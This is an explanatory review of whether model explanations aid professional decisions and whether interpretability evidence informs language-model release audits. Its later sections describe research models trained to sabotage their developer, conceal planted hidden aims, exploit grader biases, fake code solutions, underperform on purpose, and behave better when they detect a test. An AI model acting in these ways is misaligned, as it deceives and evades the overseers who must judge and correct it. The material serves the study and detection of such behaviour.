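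In the interviews, analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions, and wanted the screen to show the relevant details prominently. Two members of the team, Chen and Talwalkar (2023), describe an attempt at this kind of help in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* In their experiment, people stood in for conference organisers matching papers to reviewers. Highlights from popular explanation techniques made people more confident but led to significantly worse decisions. A different tool highlighted similar passages in the two documents, regardless of what the model had used, and people did better with it than with the model's score alone.

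The result suggests that professionals may need help with the case they are deciding more than an explanation of the model. However, the participants were not real conference organisers, and the researchers designed the winning tool for this one task.

### Hiring, lending and child welfare

In public services, much of the evidence concerns human oversight, with or without explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues, in their earlier paper on public policy, note that front-line staff often decide both whether to intervene and which kind of help to offer. An explanation might help with the second decision even if it doesn't help with the first. For example, a counsellor who learns that a pupil's risk score is high mainly because of missed school days might call the parents instead of arranging a tutor. The paper describes such uses but does not test them.

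The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how professionals oversee discriminatory AI advice. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made simulated hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from an AI designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated.

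Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair AI, their decisions were less biased by gender but still affected by their own prejudices. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override an AI.

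These results support Ben Green's doubts about making human oversight the main safeguard. They provide less evidence about explanations, because the main comparison was between fair and unfair advice. Discrimination is also hard to see one case at a time, since a recruiter who rejects one qualified woman on an AI's advice may have no reason to suspect a pattern.

Studies of real child-welfare screening decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, are more encouraging. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a hotline worker decides whether the agency should investigate. Since 2016, workers have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, computed from government records, but not the reasons for it.

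*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, examined whether workers noticed errors after a technical fault caused a child welfare screening tool to display some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, compared workers' decisions with what the tool alone would have decided. The tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation, while the gap under workers' decisions was 9 points.

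The workers managed this without explanations of the score. They had heard the caller's account, which the tool had not used, so they could compare it with the score. Anna Kawakami, Venkatesh Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed and observed workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). They found that workers relied on this wider knowledge of a case, that they had to guess how the tool reached its scores, and that pressure from the organisation affected how much they followed it. Explanations might have made the guesses more accurate, but these studies did not test whether explanations would have improved the decisions.

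These findings also don't show that workers can catch every kind of error. Workers can more easily question a score that conflicts with the caller's account than one that reflects a bias they share. A smaller racial gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better for children, because researchers rarely learn what would have happened to a child if the agency had handled the case differently.

### Comparing the domains

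| Study | Who decided | Comparison | Effect of explanations | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Hospital clinicians, simulated cases | Same ratings without heatmaps | Small gain with a good model | Clinicians did much worse, with or without heatmaps |
| Gaube and colleagues | Physicians, simulated cases | Advice without annotations | Gain for non-specialists | Not tested |
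| Chanda and colleagues (2025) | Dermatologists, simulated cases | Same people, earlier | Gain of 2.8 points | Average includes both right and wrong advice |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | Fraud analysts, past orders | Score without explanations | Slower, more confident, no better | Mostly cases the model was unsure about |
| Joint Research Centre | Recruiters and bankers, simulated cases | Fair and discriminatory AI | Not the main comparison | Followed unfair advice as often as fair advice |
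| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Hotline workers, real reports | Right and wrong scores | Not tested | Followed wrong scores less often |

The favourable results come mainly from medical images, where an explanation can point to something a doctor can see. A fraud analyst who learns that an order's delivery address raised its score still can't see whether the customer is honest. Whether the user can check what the explanation points to may matter more than whether the work is medical or financial, since Jabbour's heatmaps were also on X-rays and did little to expose the biased models.

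Professionals caught errors most clearly in Allegheny County, where they had information that the model lacked and their decisions affected real families. The decisions made by Jabbour's clinicians and the Joint Research Centre's participants had no such consequences. That might explain some of the difference, but the tasks and the errors also differed. Most of these studies used older predictive models. A language model that answers a doctor's questions about a case could help more, or it could lead the doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

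### Approving and buying are different decisions

The professionals in these studies were not asked to approve, reject or choose between models. The fraud analysts worked with a model that the retailer had already deployed, and the clinicians in Jabbour's study could ignore a biased model's rating but could not withdraw the model.

The results can still inform some buyers' decisions. A retailer could reasonably keep the fraud score and leave the explanations off until someone finds a version that helps. A hospital should not accept a little-tested model just because it expects its doctors to notice when the heatmaps look wrong. It could ask the seller for results by age group and test the model on its own recent patients.

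A public agency also has to consider how many people it can help. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a mental-health outreach programme with enough staff to contact only 200 people at a time. Its managers need to know how many of the 200 people the model ranks highest need help, which they can measure on past records. They also need to know whom the model leaves out, and explanations of why it ranked people just below the cut-off might help them investigate this.

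## Evidence from inside language models in release decisions

The managers of an outreach programme can check a model's ranking against past records, but a developer deciding whether to release a large language model has no such records because people will use it for tasks nobody has listed. Behavioural tests, which record what the model does in chosen situations, cover only a sample of those tasks, and according to Amodei's argument, a deceptive model might behave well whenever someone tests it. Developers therefore also look for a model's reasons in the text it writes before answering and in its internal activity.

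### Where developers look for reasons

The easiest evidence to read is the reasoning that many language models write out before an answer, which sometimes reveals things that the answer does not. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that Anthropic trained to sabotage the company's own work, to see whether its auditors would notice. In one test conversation, a fictional employee pressed such a model to deploy another AI system without permission. The model refused, which looks like good behaviour, but in its written reasoning it mentioned a "hidden goal" of sabotaging Anthropic and considered whether the request was a test.

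An admission in a model's written reasoning is a strong reason to investigate, but its absence is weak evidence of safety, because the reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which models used information they had received by accident, such as leaked test cases for coding problems, without disclosing it. OpenAI has also said that written reasoning has become less dependable for monitoring.

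A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal states. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The simplest probe turns that list, h, into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w gives each activation a weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. To build a probe for false statements, researchers record the activations for statements they know to be true or false, then fit w and b. The probe takes little compute to run on thousands of conversations, so a reviewer could use it to measure how often a warning sign appears. However, someone has to choose the property and supply labelled examples. If the false examples happen to be longer, the probe may learn to detect length instead of falsehood.

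Probes can also help a developer decide where to restrict a model. Orgad and colleagues cite work that uses internal states to predict when a model will fail on unfamiliar inputs. A developer could send those inputs to a person or a different system.

Sparse autoencoders don't require anyone to choose a property in advance. A single activation usually takes part in many unrelated patterns, so reading the numbers one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder approximates the whole list as a sum of patterns, called features:

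h ≈ b + Σ aᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a fixed pattern, or feature, that the autoencoder has learned, and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is active in this piece of text. Training pushes most of the aᵢ to zero, so only a few features are active at once. A person or another language model then reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a label for it, such as "criticism of government".

Even the short list can contain many uninteresting features, so Cywiński and colleagues ranked them by

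score = average activation in the chosen text × log(1 / d)

where d measures how often the feature is active in general. A feature that is active almost everywhere scores close to zero. In one example, the researchers had trained a model to answer as if the user were a woman but to deny knowing the user's gender. While it wrote the denial, features associated with women were strongly active. They picked this example for its clarity, and most displays are harder to read. A label is also only someone's summary of a pattern, and it can be wrong.

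### The search for a planted aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a release reviewer's problem. They gave a language model a hidden aim and asked four teams who did not know the aim to investigate the model.

The aim concerned reward models, the automated graders that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases in these graders, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or urge people to vote. They then trained it to exploit some of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. The resulting model added unwanted film recommendations and would not say why.

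The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the aim. The fourth team, which could only send messages and read the replies, did not.

This is encouraging for developers, who have full access to their own models, but it doesn't show how much the internal tools contributed. The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the internal states, and the training documents described the biases in plain English. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sparse autoencoder also had an advantage, because it had learned its features partly from those same documents.

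The model's outputs also contained clues. When Marks and colleagues had the model continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour, instead of answering as the assistant, 11.4% of the continuations revealed something about the biases. If the continuations were independent, ten of them would include at least one clue about 70% of the time (1 − 0.886¹⁰). An auditor can do this without seeing internal states, but needs to send the model text outside the usual chat format, which many outside users can't do.

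Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic had AI agents replay it. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025) reports that an agent with chat, data-search and internal tools found the aim in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic reports that both the internal tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. This is the best evidence that internal tools helped in this game, although the researchers had also used the game to develop the agents.

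Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues then built a public version of the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. This time, methods based on outputs almost never revealed the model's aim. An off-the-shelf sparse autoencoder did better. One of its 20 most active features responded when the model exploited a bias by recommending a film or writing a number with a needless decimal point. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for. The feature was also active on chemistry terms and other technical text, so an auditor might have dismissed it. The researchers say they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team.

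### Benchmarks with many planted behaviours

One planted aim can't show which tools work in general. Cywiński and colleagues trained one kind of model to hide a secret word, another to hide an encoded instruction, and a third to hide the user's gender. They then gave a small language model the results of different techniques and asked it to guess the secret. Sparse autoencoders consistently improved its guesses more than simple baselines did. But the most effective techniques used only text, such as forcing the model with the secret to begin its answer with "My secret is".

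In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a bias towards Russia's interests, and faking solutions to programming problems. They put each one in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, varying how they planted it and how they trained the model not to admit it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

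| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many forced openings to the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only inputs and outputs, and a helper model writes the many prompts they need. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat.

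On the easiest type of model, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, roughly equivalent to an auditor consistently finding one more of the 14 behaviours. On models trained more strongly against admitting their behaviours, internal tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type.

Two cases from *AuditBench* help explain the poor results. In both, the tool supplied a relevant clue, but the agent followed it up in only one. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when asked about specific laws. In one version, ordinary chat exposed this in 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8 by showing features about regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. In models that faked solutions to programming problems, the autoencoder showed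 features about competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

The benchmark probably understates what experts can do with sparse autoencoders. The agent saw features from 50 generic prompts, and a bias about particular laws may not be active when the prompt is about something else. Adebayo and colleagues found the same weakness in saliency maps, which could not highlight a hospital tag that wasn't in the picture. A human specialist could choose better prompts, but only after forming a suspicion. The agent was also a fairly small model. However, the planted behaviours came from narrow extra training, which tends to leave clearer internal traces than ordinary training.

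A reviewer should be cautious about the high scores as well. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. An auditor also gets ten guesses, and can be wrong nine times and still succeed. Someone deciding whether to release a model would have to investigate all ten guesses, and the model might have nothing wrong with it.

### A blind test of an audit before release

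For their sabotage test, Treutlein and colleagues trained two harmless models as well as three saboteurs, all based on a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations with each model. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

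He classified all five models correctly, which someone guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of doing. He put the probability that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic at over 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the harmless models. For the saboteurs, he wrote that he "would try hard to block broad deployment".

Few experiments on any kind of explanation record a recommendation about release so directly. The recommendation was based on conversations, including the models' written reasoning, rather than on probes or features. Bowman's reading was essential because the automated summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but the software's averages over thousands of conversations hid it. He found it by reading the conversations that scored highest for worrying or bizarre behaviour.

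The test was easier because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. Treutlein and colleagues say that subtler models, or models that recognise a test, might go undetected. The test involved only five models and one auditor, who is also an author, so it shows that the audit can work on obvious cases but provides little evidence of how often it would.

### When a language model stands in for the judge

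Guo and colleagues used their method for valuing explanations on a simpler audit. They trained one small language model on toxic internet comments and another on harmless ones. A separate language model, Qwen3-14B, was given a piece of text and one model's continuation of it, and had to judge whether that model was toxic. Because the judge was not a person, the experiment can't show what a person would do.

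In some versions, the judge also saw labels for one to five features from a sparse autoencoder. Accuracy did not change with one or two features, and rose by 2 points with three, 3 with four and 4 with five. An ideal judge could have gained nearly all the available value from three features. Guo and colleagues conclude that the judge failed to use much of the information it had, and they suggest training as a remedy.

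Internal evidence could help in principle. The proof that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal user assumes that the explanation follows from the input and the prediction. In an audit, however, the reviewer is trying to learn about the model itself, and two models can write the same sentence with different internal activity. In practice, a reviewer could read a few hundred outputs, which would probably be enough to identify a model trained on toxic comments without examining any features.

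Anthropic obtained a similar result with a pipeline called CHIVE, in which an AI agent read a conversation and judged whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Agents that also had a tool for reading the model's activations, such as a sparse autoencoder, did no better than an agent that saw only the conversation. The task is a version of the counterfactual simulation test used on people. The result suggests that internal tools do not yet make a model's behaviour easier to predict, at least for an AI reader.

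### What developers report before release

Anthropic has published more about evidence from inside its models than most developers have. It audited Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 before releasing them in 2025. One of the agents it used on real models had tools for examining their internals, but the findings Anthropic described in detail for Claude 4 came from another agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model.

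Internal evidence was more prominent in the system card for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's published report on that model's safety tests. Researchers found internal patterns associated with artificial or suspicious situations. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This helps a reviewer because it suggests that some of the good test results depended on the model detecting that the situation was artificial, which conversations alone would not easily show.

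Anthropic released the model. Orgad and colleagues list this audit among their examples of interpretability work with concrete and well-tested uses, but they do not name a decision that it changed, although their own definition requires one. None of these accounts reports that an internal finding stopped, delayed or restricted a release. The findings may have made Anthropic more confident in its decision, or led it to retrain something before that decision, but readers can't tell.

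Behavioural tests can point to a decision more directly, as they did in Bowman's blind test of the saboteurs. For example, testers can check whether a model stays within its authorised scope by giving it limited permissions and recording what it does. If it exceeds those permissions, they can conclude that it isn't ready without knowing why it did so, although they would need to know why to fix it.

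Almost all this evidence comes from developers assessing their own products. They choose the tests, decide what counts as a serious finding, and have a commercial interest in releasing the model. Cywiński and colleagues note that outside auditors generally get no access to a model's internal states before release, so they can't repeat the internal analyses. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes one partial exception, limited to behavioural tests, in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for tendencies such as sycophancy and self-preservation. Those models were already public, so the results could not inform the original decisions to release them.

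### Whether internal tools deserve more investment

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, particularly in unfamiliar kinds of message. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The comparison favored probes because the researchers knew what they wanted to detect and could train a probe to find it, whereas supporters of sparse autoencoders mainly hope to find problems that nobody has thought of. *AuditBench* tested something closer to that use, and sparse autoencoders did poorly there too.

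Other evidence supports examining a model's internals. *AuditBench* cites a 2025 exercise in which auditors who saw only outputs could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. It also cites an experiment by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after extra training. This agent identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. A developer has the earlier version of its own model, so it could easily add this comparison to a release review.

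Orgad and colleagues think the main problem is how researchers judge their work. A paper can succeed by offering a new method without showing that it has a practical use, and researchers often compare internal tools only with one another. They cite the AxBench benchmark, where prompting and retraining often controlled language models better than internal methods did. They want researchers to name the people who could act on a finding, say what those people should do differently, and test whether this works better than a simpler alternative. For regulators and safety teams, they suggest asking whether internal evidence makes monitoring cheaper than a blunt measure such as pausing deployment.

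Some researchers object that nobody can predict which discoveries will become useful. David Bau, for example, defends curiosity-driven research. Orgad and colleagues agree that such work has value and do not ask every paper to be immediately useful. The objection is reasonable for basic research but much weaker when a company cites evidence from inside a model as a reason to trust a product. Orgad and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can yet use interpretability methods to verify that a model has no dangerous mechanisms, even when its weights are public.

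A developer could apply their standard to its own releases with little extra work. Its review team could record what it would decide from the behavioural tests alone, then record its decision again after seeing the findings from inside the model. The developer could publish both.
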